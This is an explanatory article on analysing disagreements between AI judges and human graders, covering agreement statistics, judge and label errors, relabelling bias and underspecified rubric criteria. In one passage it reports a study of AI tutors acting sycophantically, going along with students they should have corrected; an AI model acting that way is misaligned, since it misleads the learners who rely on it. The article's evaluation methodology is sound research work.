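# Error analysis of disagreements between AI judges and human labels

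## The judge, the criterion and the human label

An AI judge is a language model that grades an AI system's output against written conditions called criteria. For example, a shop that runs a customer-service assistant can give the judge a customer's question, the assistant's reply and a criterion stating what a good reply must do. The judge returns a verdict, usually with reasons. A set of criteria is a rubric. The criterion owner is the person or body whose intent the criterion is meant to express and who may rule on doubtful cases, such as the shop's head of customer service or its legal department.

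Teams use AI judges because a product can generate far more output than people can read. To find out how far to trust the judge's verdicts, they have people grade a sample of the same outputs. A human label is a person's verdict on an output under a criterion, and a disagreement is a case where the judge's verdict differs from the human label. Error analysis of disagreements means reading these cases one at a time, working out why the verdicts differ, and changing whatever was at fault, which may be the judge's instructions, the criterion or the label. Sometimes nothing was at fault, and two sensible people would have disagreed about the case in the same way.

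### What teams do with the verdicts

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows an earlier survey in sorting the uses of language models as judges into three kinds: measuring how well a system performs, constructing data, and improving a model during training. The judge may grade one output at a time, choose between two, or rank a list, with or without a reference answer. Pass-or-fail verdicts on single outputs are the easiest to check against human labels, because each verdict either matches the label or doesn't.

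The most familiar use of an AI judge is measurement. A team runs the judge over last week's replies, reports the share that pass, and uses that figure to decide whether a new version of the assistant is fit to release.

Judges can filter data before it is used to train or test a model. *DKL* (2026), a paper on teaching new knowledge to language models, used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness. It dropped every pair that scored below 10, which cut one set from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that human readers had found ill-formed. Because these were test data, how the judge applied criteria such as usefulness helped determine which questions were used in the later experiments.

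In reinforcement learning, a judge's verdict can serve as the reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes experiments in which a small language model writes eight responses to each query, a judge scores them, and training favours the responses that score above the rest of their group. If all eight receive the same score, the model learns nothing from that query. Constitutional AI, an older training method from Anthropic, also uses a model's judgments for training. A model picks the more harmless of two responses, and its choice is used in the next stage of tuning, as Eugene Yan describes in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*.

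A flaw in the wording of a criterion affects all of these uses. Suppose the criterion is "The reply gives the customer the correct return policy", and the judge fails any reply that states the right deadline but leaves out who pays the postage, although the shop would accept such a reply. On a dashboard, the assistant then looks worse than it is. In a filter, the judge throws out good short replies. When its verdicts are used as reward, they train the assistant to recite the postage terms even to customers who asked only about the deadline. Five human graders would probably have read "the correct return policy" in more than one way, and anyone who compared their labels would have noticed. A single judge tends to apply the same reading to fifty thousand replies, so its results look consistent and are easily mistaken for correct.

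### Two hundred replies about returns

The following example uses the same criterion, "The reply gives the customer the correct return policy", but the shop and the figures are invented. An assistant answers customers' questions about returning goods. The team takes 200 of its replies, and the judge and a person each grade every reply against the criterion.

| | Human label: pass | Human label: fail | Total |
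|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 122 | 14 (false passes) | 136 |
| Judge: fail | 18 (false fails) | 46 | 64 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

A false pass is a case that the judge passed and the human failed, and a false fail is a case that the judge failed and the human passed. The names describe the direction of the disagreement and do not imply that the human is right. They also avoid a common confusion over "false positives", whose meaning depends on whether passing or failing counts as positive.

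Agreement is the share of cases on which the two verdicts match: 122 + 46 = 168 out of 200, or 84%. Some of those matches would have come about by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected from two graders who passed and failed at the same rates but without regard to the case in hand:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

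The human passed 70% of the replies and the judge 68%. Two graders assigning verdicts at random at those rates would both pass 0.70 × 0.68 = 47.6% of the replies and both fail 0.30 × 0.32 = 9.6%, agreeing on 57.2%. The observed agreement was 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or about 0.63. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means the verdicts always match.

The correction matters most when one verdict is rare. If the human had passed 190 of the 200 replies, a judge that passed everything would reach 95% agreement with a kappa of 0, but it would catch none of the 10 bad replies. For this reason Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps companies evaluate their AI products, advises against relying on raw agreement when the classes are unbalanced (*Your AI Product Needs Evals*, 2024). In their guide *AI Evals*, he and Shreya Shankar recommend measuring separately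 the share of actual failures that the judge catches and the share of good outputs that it passes. Measured against the human labels, the judge in the constructed example catches 46 of 60 failures (77%) and passes 122 of 140 good replies (87%).

Those rates show which way the judge errs, which agreement does not. If all 32 disagreements were false passes, agreement would still be 84%, but the judge would catch only 28 of the 60 failures. Kappa would drop to about 0.55, but that number alone wouldn't show the direction of the errors either. A shop that fears giving customers wrong information would care a great deal about that direction.

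None of these figures shows whether the judge or the human grader was right. The table could be the same whether the grader or the judge made the mistake on the 32 replies where they disagreed, and a team can only find out by rereading those replies.

### Policy experts and GPT-4

An early public account of how a team might do this is OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023), which sets out a procedure for improving a platform's written rules on what people may post. Most of the text to be labelled came from people, not an AI system. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) marks this difference by separating the model as "annotator" from the model as "evaluator". The same method of comparing labels can be used in both cases.

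Policy experts first write a guideline and use it to label a small number of examples, which OpenAI called the golden set. GPT-4 then reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the definitions, and clarify the guideline. GPT-4 labels the examples again using the revised guideline, and the experts repeat the process until they are satisfied with the guideline.

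OpenAI claimed that this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. Human moderators take varying amounts of time to absorb a rule change, while a model applies the new text at once. The more lasting idea is to treat a disagreement as evidence about the rule's wording. A reader who has only the text can expose an ambiguity that an expert who knows the intended meaning may never notice.

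The published steps, however, use each discrepancy to revise the policy text and do not include a step for correcting an expert's label. The process also ends when the experts are satisfied. Both points matter because OpenAI suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model that could handle large volumes of content. The smaller model would learn any misreading left in the policy and would keep applying it after the experts had moved on to other work.

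OpenAI has since released models made for the same job as the 2023 procedure. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two of them in October 2025, with weights that anyone may download and run. Each takes a written policy and the content to be judged, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A conventional moderation classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled, without seeing the policy itself, so it has to be retrained when the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer edits the policy and runs the content through again. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the safety group ROOST, recommends such trial runs before a new policy takes effect, to find overly broad definitions, unclear examples and borderline cases.

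How well the models apply a policy is harder to judge from the published results. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. These scores can't be compared directly with the 84% in the returns example, because the test gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the golden labels on all of them. A model that was 90% accurate on each of seven independent policies would score about 48%. On a public moderation dataset, both models reached an F1 score (which combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct) of 82.9%. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands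 of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy.

The same evaluation found that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was asked to apply. A judge's explanation is a useful clue to why it failed a reply, but anyone reviewing a disagreement still has to check the explanation against the criterion and the reply.

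Even with better models, someone still has to write the rules. In March 2026 OpenAI followed up with a set of prewritten policies, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). According to the user guide, one of the biggest challenges developers face is defining policies that capture the risks to teenagers and that real systems can apply consistently.

### One expert and a spreadsheet

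Honeycomb sells software that engineers use to investigate how their computer systems are running. In early 2023 it built Query Assistant, which turns a request in ordinary language into a query in Honeycomb's own format. On o11ycast's *Ep. #79, AI and Otel*, Phillip Carter, a principal product manager at the company, explained that it was meant for newcomers who could describe what they wanted but did not know how to write the query. The team first measured success by whether the assistant produced a query that ran, which code can check. Whether the query answers what the user asked is harder to check with code, so Husain helped build an AI judge to do it.

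Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024) presents the case as a model for other teams. It begins with a single expert, here Carter, whose judgement defines success. The expert marks each output pass or fail, depending on whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique explaining why. Husain rejects scales from 1 to 5 because nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4. He argues that a forced choice also makes experts spell out expectations they had never put into words.

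The judge's instructions included information about the query language, some guidelines, and worked examples with Carter's critiques. In one example, a user asks for the slowest trace (the record of a single request as it passes through a system). The assistant's query finds the longest duration but does not group the results by trace, so the user would see a maximum over time without learning which trace it belonged to. The verdict is "bad", and anyone who knows the query language could have worked out why. In another example, a user asks for a count per hour, and the assistant sets the query to cover one hour. This is also "bad", because a request for hourly figures needs a range of at least ten hours before any pattern shows. The judge could not have inferred that minimum from the words "per hour". The critique supplied it from what Carter knew about using the product.

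Husain reports that every few days he sent Carter a spreadsheet with the judge's verdict and critique on each query, and Carter added his own for 25 to 50 examples at a time. Husain compared the two sets, adjusted the judge's instructions by hand and tracked the agreement rate. After three rounds, agreement was above 90%. About half of the queries were failures, which makes this figure more informative than it would be on lopsided data. If both graders fail half the cases, 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.8.

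Carter changed as well. He said that reading the judge's reasoning made him realise that "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases". Husain reports seeing this repeatedly and counts it among the benefits of the process. It is a benefit, since an expert cannot teach a standard that he applies unevenly, but it also makes the 90% agreement harder to interpret. Carter could see the judge's verdict and critique when he gave his own, so his labels were not blind. Some of the rise in agreement may have come from the judge moving towards Carter and some from Carter moving towards the judge, and the agreement rate alone cannot separate the two.

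The case is weak evidence that the method works in general. Because there was only one expert, we cannot tell how often a second competent person would have sided with the judge. The batches were also small. If the judge matched the expert on 45 of 50 examples, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Husain also reports no test on new cases that played no part in the revisions. Later batches may well have contained new queries, which would have been a partial test, but he does not say so. In their guide, Husain and Shankar now call for a set of labelled examples that the team leaves untouched until it has finished changing the judge.

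### Why the verdicts differ

When Carter and the judge disagreed about a query at Honeycomb, the judge's instructions may have needed changing, or the query may have been one of the edge cases on which Carter had been inconsistent. Husain and Shankar say a team may find problems such as missing context, vague instructions and bad labels. They advise reading some disagreements by hand before letting software tune the judge's prompt, because software that optimizes only for agreement can miss problems outside the prompt. The 32 disagreements about returns also need to be read by hand, and each can have one of four causes.

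A disagreement is a judge error if the criterion and the available information settle the case and the judge's verdict is wrong, for example because it passed a reply that names the wrong deadline. It is a label error if they settle the case and the human label is wrong, perhaps because the grader was working from last year's policy. The criterion is underspecified if its text permits both verdicts but its owner wants, or on reflection would want, only one, as with the reply that gives the right deadline but leaves out the postage. The remaining cases are persistent differences, where competent people still disagree after someone has clarified the text and everyone has the same information.

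## Errors by the judge and errors in the labels

With both judge errors and label errors, the criterion and the available information are enough to determine the correct verdict. If the shop gives customers 30 days to return goods and the assistant tells a customer 14, the reply fails, and a judge or labeler that passes it has made a mistake. The mistake doesn't affect what "the correct return policy" means, so neither kind of error is by itself a reason to redefine the criterion.

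Sometimes the judge gets a case wrong because it never received the information needed to decide it. This still counts as a judge error, because the judge consists of the model, its prompt and any documents supplied with it.

In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an AI judge decided whether security tools' findings matched known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security independently labelled 50 of the findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. Both disagreements with the judge were false fails. Two people with the same training can make the same mistake, but when they agree this consistently, it makes sense to check for judge error first.

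### How judges go wrong

A judge can describe a reply correctly and still return the wrong verdict. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a case from checks run before a larger experiment on rewriting criteria. The case involves C31, a two-step criterion from HealthBench, which grades AI replies in medical conversations against physician-written criteria. A reply fails the first step if it asks the user follow-up questions to get more information, and fails the second if it states what information the user could usefully provide. The judge must mark `criteria_met = true` if the reply passes both steps and `false` if it fails either.

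In a simple test by Han and Kim, a user says that a clinic's directory lists Desk Azure as the place to collect a printed visit summary and that the directory contains everything needed, then asks where to go. The good reply names Desk Azure, while the bad reply asks which desk the directory names and which document the user is collecting.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, marked both replies `true`. In its explanation for the bad reply, it mentioned the follow-up questions and wrote that such a reply should fail under Step 1, but then concluded that "the criteria is met (meaning it fails the rubric requirement)". GPT-6 Luna, a small model from OpenAI, also passed the bad reply, but it returned only a score, so we cannot tell whether it made the same mistake.

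Han and Kim describe Haiku's explanation as coming before the verdict, but the output they print has the verdict first. If the model generated the text in that order, it gave the verdict `true` before explaining it, and asking for the explanation first might have helped. However, software can reorder such fields when it saves them, so the printed output doesn't establish which the model generated first.

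Other judge errors occur because the judge lacks a fact or fails to apply it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) used a judge to label individual fields in bibliography entries, and a person independently labelled 521 of the fields by the same procedure. They disagreed on 102. A paper's preprint and published version often have different DOIs (permanent identifiers). The human recognised these as versions of one work but the judge did not, which accounts for 29 of the disagreements. Adding a sentence about preprints to the judge's instructions might prevent most of these. Another 37 disagreements involved mismatched entry types.

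A judge can also compare an answer too literally with a reference answer. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on South Korean fire-safety law. The test includes 876 questions that people had sent to a government portal, with the National Fire Agency's official answers. GPT-4o acted as judge and was given the question, the official answer and the AI's answer. It had to return 1 if the AI's answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and 0 otherwise. Two of the authors also rated answers, and they had the relevant legal documents too.

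The judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers they both graded. In another 10.8% of cases, the judge failed an answer the humans had passed, and in the remaining 0.9% it passed one they had failed, so more than nine in ten disagreements were false fails. Taking the human ratings as correct, the judge caught 97% of the bad answers but passed only 85% of the good ones.

Chae and colleagues found that the false fails occurred mostly where the official answer was short. The judge treated that answer as complete and marked down correct details it left out. In their example, someone asked whether a vehicle ramp open to the outside air needs fire detectors throughout. The official answer said that the ramp could fall under an exemption for places where air flows in from outside, and advised asking the local fire station. The AI listed the exemptions in the technical standard, including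 that one. The humans passed the AI's answer, but the judge failed it. The judge could have checked the other exemptions if its prompt had included the legal documents, but it had only the official answer.

Judge error may not explain all of the 10.8%. The judge gave no reasons, so the authors had to infer why it failed each answer. Elsewhere they suggest that it also failed accurate answers for containing too *little* detail. The criterion is at fault where its wording permits both verdicts, and "sufficiently comprehensive" does not define how much detail is enough. A strict human might have failed the ramp answer too, because the list does not show whether this particular ramp qualifies.

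### Is a criterion unclear if a capable judge misreads it?

Han and Kim describe C31 as a case of ambiguity in how a negated criterion maps onto an output value. Their view can be extended into an objection to the whole category of judge error. On that objection, if a capable judge misreads a criterion, then the criterion was unclear, and the fault lies with whoever wrote it, not the judge.

C31 is a hard case because its wording is awkward. The judge has to answer `true` when something is absent, but the name `criteria_met` suggests that `true` means the described behaviour is present. Still, the criterion also specifies which value to give when a step fails, and the bad reply fails under any reading of it. Haiku even included the right condition in its explanation. The criterion's owner would have no ambiguity to resolve.

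The objection also makes a criterion's clarity depend on who reads it. Han and Kim report the error for two small models, both running without reasoning. If every misreading showed that a criterion was unclear, C31 could become clear when a team switched to a better model, even though its wording had not changed.

The objection is right that bad wording causes errors and is worth fixing. The fix changes the criterion's wording but not its meaning. An edit changes the meaning if it changes the correct verdict on any possible reply. C31 could be reworded to read: "Answer FAIL if the reply asks the user for more information or says what information would help. Otherwise answer PASS." Every reply that failed before would still fail. Adding "unless the question is needed for the patient's safety" would change the meaning because some of those replies would then pass, and only the owner can approve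 such a change.

An edit meant to tidy the wording can cross this line by accident. For example, if someone shortened C31 by dropping its second step, a reply would pass if it asked no question but listed the information the user should send. A good way to catch this is to compare the correct verdicts on old cases before and after the edit.

### Repairing the judge

The output format is the first thing to check when a verdict is inverted. Some of HealthBench's 34 official criteria tell the judge to fill in a `criteria_met` field, while Han and Kim's experiment asked for a score, so they gave all 34 the same output instruction. They also raised GPT-6 Luna's reasoning setting from none to low after it failed to rank good replies above bad ones. They do not report which change helped with C31, if either did, so C31 is good evidence that inverted verdicts happen but weak evidence about how to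 fix them. For Haiku, they relaxed the entry check to allow one tied pair of replies, and disclosed that they did this after seeing the tie.

The software around the model can also be at fault. In a controlled test, Han and Kim found that one provider's batch service ignored the required output format in all 20 requests, but followed it in all 20 when they specified the format through a different field. Simple score outputs had looked fine with either field, so a team should test every output format it intends to use.

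If the judge lacks a fact or a document, the team should supply it. If the judge applies a reference answer too literally, the team should specify that the reference is one acceptable answer, and which of its points a good answer must contain. Chae and colleagues suggest varying the prompt or using several judge models. That might make the grading less strict, but models given only the official answer still can't check a claim against the law.

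Sometimes the judge model is not good enough for the task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compares JEV, a cheap service that returns a verdict without reasoning, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On HaluEval, where the judge checks an answer against a supplied passage, JEV matched the existing labels 87.3% of the time and GPT-6 88.4%. On JudgeBench, which includes mathematics, code and logic puzzles, JEV matched 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%. A human reviewer who saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts reviewed the 69 JudgeBench cases where exactly one judge matched the label. The final human decisions favoured GPT-6 on 57 of them and JEV on one. GPT-6 cost about 277 times as much per judgment, so paying for it makes sense mainly where the judge has to work out the answer itself.

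### How labels go wrong

Annotators sometimes click the wrong option, misread a sentence, or attach a comment to the wrong case. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find such mistakes. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

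One pair of sentences concerned missionaries in Asia. The first said that "they" had made little effort to convert local people, and the second said that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert them. All four annotators marked a contradiction, but one also marked that the second sentence followed from the first, explaining that both suggested "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has a speaker, and the explanation seems to belong to another pair. In the second round, all four annotators rejected the explanation, including its writer.

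A second example is less clear. The text said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later withdrew the label, presumably because the lowest price does not determine the highest. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the label.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if no annotator upheld their own explanation for it. By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. They also describe 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) as containing self-identified errors. That figure must count every item with at least one explanation that its annotator did not uphold, since 129 labels cannot come from 188 different items.

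*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses these data, points out that explanations written during labelling record the annotator's actual reasoning, whereas later ones may be rationalisations. The second round also lets researchers separate a person's inconsistency with their own earlier labels from differences between people. But the error rate does not carry over to ordinary grading, because the 500 items came from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. The annotators also read one another's explanations before reconsidering their own, so some may have changed their minds about cases that really were open to interpretation. Those changes would not indicate label errors in the sense used here.

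Even careful graders can assign wrong labels when they lack the right information. In 2022 South Korea replaced its national fire-safety code with two new ones, and Chae and colleagues found that search engines often still ranked pages with the old code highest. A grader who looked up the rule online could easily have used the old code to label an answer. Chae and colleagues avoided this by giving their raters the relevant documents.

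A labeller's standards can also shift during labelling. Phillip Carter noticed this at Honeycomb when he saw that he had judged edge cases inconsistently. If the criterion settles such cases, some of the labels are errors and need correcting. If it doesn't, the drift is a sign that the criterion is underspecified.

The standard may even change after the graders have finished. In SummEval, a collection of news summaries, three experts rated from 1 to 5 how consistent each summary was with its article. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version with yes-or-no labels, in which a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. A summary with two 5s and a 4 therefore gets the same label as one full of invented facts, although perhaps no expert meant to equate the two.

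### How often the judge was right

Several groups have asked people to re-judge cases where models contradicted existing labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four datasets on whether a text is consistent with its source. They combined the verdicts of four language models, and two authors reviewed every example where the combined verdict differed from the label. The reviewers worked independently, without seeing the label or the combined verdict, and then discussed their differences.

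Li and colleagues reviewed cases from three other test sets. One team member first decided each case without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. The plan called for a second person, but a language model did the second pass, and an author decided the 39 cases on which the two passes differed. Atasoy and colleagues' two reviewers, by contrast, saw the original label and the verdicts and reasons of two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

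The table gives the results. For the last five test sets, it includes only cases where two models agreed with each other but disagreed with the label.

| Test set | Did reviewers see the verdicts? | Cases reviewed | Reviewers sided with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | No | 63 | 27 (43%) |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | No | 55 | 34 (62%) |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | No | 28 | 13 (46%) |
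| PAWS (paraphrases) | No | 36 | 10 (28%) |
| HaluEval (answers from a passage) | No | 26 | 24 (92%) |
| RewardBench (choice of reply) | No | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| JudgeBench (difficult problems) | No | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| QAGS-C (summaries) | Yes | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| SummEval (summaries) | Yes | 63 | 55 (87%) |

Across the four datasets of Nahum and colleagues, the models were right on 84 of 182 disagreements, or 46%. That share varies so much across all nine test sets that a team can't assume either side is usually right. On HaluEval, most of the disputed labels were wrong. The supplied passage supported 23 answers that had been labeled hallucinated. On JudgeBench, reviewers confirmed the label in four of the 15 cases and could not choose a single better answer in ten, so the result there does not mean that the labels were mostly right.

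The two highest figures for summaries come from the study in which reviewers could read the models' reasons. A fluent explanation may have helped them notice a real mistake or led them to see one that wasn't there, and the design cannot separate the two effects. The study's tie-breaking rule also favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, Atasoy and colleagues took a majority vote of the original label, the two models and the two reviewers, so one reviewer's support was enough to overturn a label that both models opposed.

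A model's confidence can help a team decide which labels to check first. Nahum and colleagues found that when their models' combined confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. In VariErr, GPT-4 ranked labels by how likely they were to be errors, and 46 of its top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. This ranking is useful for choosing which labels to review, but automatically changing all 100 would have introduced more errors than it fixed.

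### Why relabelling only the disagreements flatters the judge

Relabelling only the cases where the judge and the human disagree can raise their agreement but never lower it. If the reviewer upholds the human label, nothing changes, and if the reviewer overturns it, the new label matches the judge. Even reversing these labels at random would make the judge look better. Mistakes that the judge and the human share go undetected, because nobody rereads those cases.

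In the returns example, the judge and the human agreed on 168 of 200 replies. Let *d* be the number of the 32 disagreements on which a correct review overturns the human label, and *a* the number of the 168 agreements on which both were wrong. Then:

agreement after relabelling = (168 + *d*) / 200

judge's true accuracy = (168 + *d* − *a*) / 200

The first figure is too high by *a*/200. If the judge and the human label are both wrong in one of every twenty agreements, *a* is about 8 and the judge looks 4 percentage points better than it is.

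Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so they could not find errors that the models shared. Atasoy and colleagues did the same, and after relabelling, the measured accuracy of GPT-5 Mini on QAGS-C rose by 4.25 points and that of Gemini by 8.51. Part of the rise may well come from correcting wrong labels, but the procedure could not have lowered the accuracy of both models at once. On SummEval, Atasoy and colleagues reviewed only 100 of the 242 conflicts and assumed that the rest would turn out the same way.

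Graders sometimes agree and are both wrong. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two AI judges graded whether AI tutors were sycophantic, meaning that the tutors went along with students they should have corrected. The authors reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and a random sample of 100 on which they agreed. In ten of those 100, both judges had passed a tutor that the authors found sycophantic. The study compared two AI judges rather than a judge and a person, but a review of only the disagreements would have missed all ten cases.

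The remedy is to add a random sample of agreements to the review without telling the reviewer which cases are agreements. Li and colleagues included 20 cases on which both judges had matched the label. The reviewers confirmed 18 of the labels, reached no clear decision on two and reversed none. This is reassuring, but with only 20 cases, the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 14%.

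For the returns replies, a team could reread all 32 disagreements and 40 of the 168 agreements. Each of the 40 represents 4.2 agreements, so two wrong labels among them would suggest about eight among the 168. This estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 26.

When a label turns out to be wrong, the team should correct it and log the old verdict, the new one, the reason, who decided, and which version of the policy they used. It should also report agreement with both the original and the corrected labels, as Li and colleagues did. On 240 HaluEval answers, JEV agreed with 87.5% of the original labels and GPT-6 with 86.7%, but on the corrected labels GPT-6 led by 98.3% to 95.8%. If the wrong label also served as a worked example in the judge's prompt, the team has to replace it there. And if the grader was using last year's return policy, the team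 also needs to reread the other labels from that batch, including those that matched the judge.

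## Criteria that do not settle the case

Correcting a label or repairing a judge makes sense only if the case has a right verdict. The reply that gives the correct deadline but leaves out who pays the postage may not have one. Two graders who know the shop's policy and read the criterion competently can reach opposite verdicts on it without either making a mistake.

A criterion is underspecified if its text permits more than one verdict on a case but its owner wants, or on reflection would want, only one of them. The text permits a verdict if a competent reader with all the available information could defend it without ignoring any of the words. Awkward wording alone, as in HealthBench's C31, does not make a criterion underspecified. A criterion can settle one case and leave another open. For example, a reply that gives a 14-day deadline fails the returns criterion whatever the grader thinks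 about postage.

The part of the definition about the owner excludes two situations. If the shop would be content with either verdict on the postage reply, the text has a gap but nothing needs fixing. If the text permits only one verdict and the owner wants the other, the criterion is wrong rather than unclear. For example, "You have until 14 March" plainly fails a criterion that requires every reply to state the deadline in days, but the shop may think it a perfectly good answer. The owner then has to change the criterion, and neither the judge that applied it nor the person who used common sense should be blamed.

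### Unwritten intent and intent not yet formed

The owner may already know what the criterion is supposed to mean, in which case the team can find out by asking. For example, the shop's head of customer service may have told new staff for years that postage matters only when the customer asks about it, and nobody wrote this down because everyone in the department knew it. Phillip Carter's ten-hour minimum for hourly queries at Honeycomb was the same kind of knowledge.

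In other cases, there is no existing intent to recover. A customer says she posted her parcel on day 29 and it arrived on day 33, and the assistant tells her she is entitled to a refund. If the shop has never considered whether the deadline applies to posting or arrival, its owner has to decide, and there is no intent until then.

No test cleanly separates settled views from new ones, since people often believe they have always held a view they have just formed. Varying the details of the case helps, because an owner with a settled view will probably rule the same way whether the parcel arrived on day 31 or day 40, while an owner still forming one may hesitate, ask questions or reverse an earlier answer.

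Once the owner has decided that posting by day 30 is enough, the team should regrade earlier replies about late parcels. But it shouldn't count the old labels as grader mistakes, because the graders could not have followed a rule that did not yet exist.

### Five ways to leave a case open

The table gives a constructed example of each common form. In every row, a careful grader could defend either verdict.

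| What the text lacks | Criterion | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of a term | The reply gives the customer the correct return policy. | The deadline is right, but the reply leaves out the postage terms. |
| A threshold | The reply explains how to send the item back. | The reply tells the customer to use the returns page but not where to find it. |
| A clear relation between two demands | The reply states the deadline and the postage cost if the item is faulty. | The item is not faulty, and the reply states neither. |
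| A rule for this kind of case | The reply states the deadline that applies to the purchase. | The customer wants to return a gift card. The reply correctly explains that gift cards can't be returned. |
| A priority between demands | The reply answers only what the customer asked and warns of anything that could cost them the refund. | The customer asks only for the deadline. The reply adds that opened headphones are not refundable. |

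A criterion can make two demands in one sentence and still be clear. In a pass-or-fail criterion, "states the deadline and the postage cost" normally requires both. The example in the table is ambiguous because "if the item is faulty" may apply to the postage alone or to the whole sentence. A slash or "and/or" can also create ambiguity, as can a scoring scheme that awards points without saying how many to give when half the demands are met.

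Many criteria in HealthBench Professional, a test of AI replies to clinicians, avoid this problem by stating that a reply must meet "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined 219 criteria of the "at least one" type and found 52 cases in which the response met exactly one of the listed conditions and so earned full points. The text leaves no doubt about the verdict in these cases, so anyone who thinks a response meeting all the conditions deserves more is disagreeing with the rule itself. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physician who wrote the criterion may have intended one condition to be enough for full points.

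AI judges and human labelers can disagree when the criteria are not ranked, even if every word is familiar. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether a cited web page was relevant to a claim. The prompt listed three considerations, including whether the page discussed the same topic and whether it provided supporting information. The judges also had to decide separately whether the page supported the facts in the claim.

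In one example, the claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, but the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite sum. Leung and colleagues count the textbook as relevant, but a judge that gave more weight to "supporting information" could reasonably call it irrelevant. They found that on-topic sources whose facts do not match the claim were the most common cause of disagreement about relevance.

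The human-reviewed labels counted 79.3% of sources as relevant. All eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested passed fewer, from 42.9% to 72.0%. We would expect this if the judges were treating whether a source supports the claim as part of its relevance, but judges that were simply strict would produce the same pattern. The test also exaggerates how often the problem arises, because Leung and colleagues deliberately altered about 60% of the claims to make them wrong or badly sourced.

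### How much is enough

Graders can agree on what a criterion is about and still disagree on how fully a reply must meet it. This may have happened in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model to write research plans. Each research goal had a rubric of ten items extracted from a published paper. One item required a proposed framework to handle a large number of tools "without significant increases in resource consumption".

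The AI grader had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, on matters such as specific detail, overlooked flaws and cost. It passed a rubric item only if it found no violation. Goel and colleagues also recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans for 100 research goals and grade the rubric items. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They passed 73.8% of the items for the original model's plans and 79.8% for the trained model's.

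An expert and the AI grader can both understand an item correctly and still disagree, because they apply different standards. For example, a plan might call for reusing earlier results to save computing power without explaining how. An expert could pass it because it deals with resource consumption. The AI grader would have to fail it, because the guidelines rule out claims of handling something without details of how.

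The evidence that the AI graders were stricter than the experts is indirect. Claude 4 Sonnet, applying the guidelines, judged that even the reference solutions satisfied only 24.1% of their items. But these were not the plans that the experts graded, and a language model had written them as rather vague summaries of the papers. The guidelines also cannot account for all the disagreement. When three leading models graded by the guidelines written for the human study, the kappa between their majority verdict and the human consensus was only about 0.30.

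The choice of threshold affected training. In a test with a smaller model, plans satisfied 29.7% of items after training with the guidelines, but only 19.8% when the grader had checked just whether the plan addressed each item. Claude scored both results by the strict standard, which favours the model trained on it. The comparison shows that the two readings reward different behaviour, but it does not show that experts prefer the strict reading.

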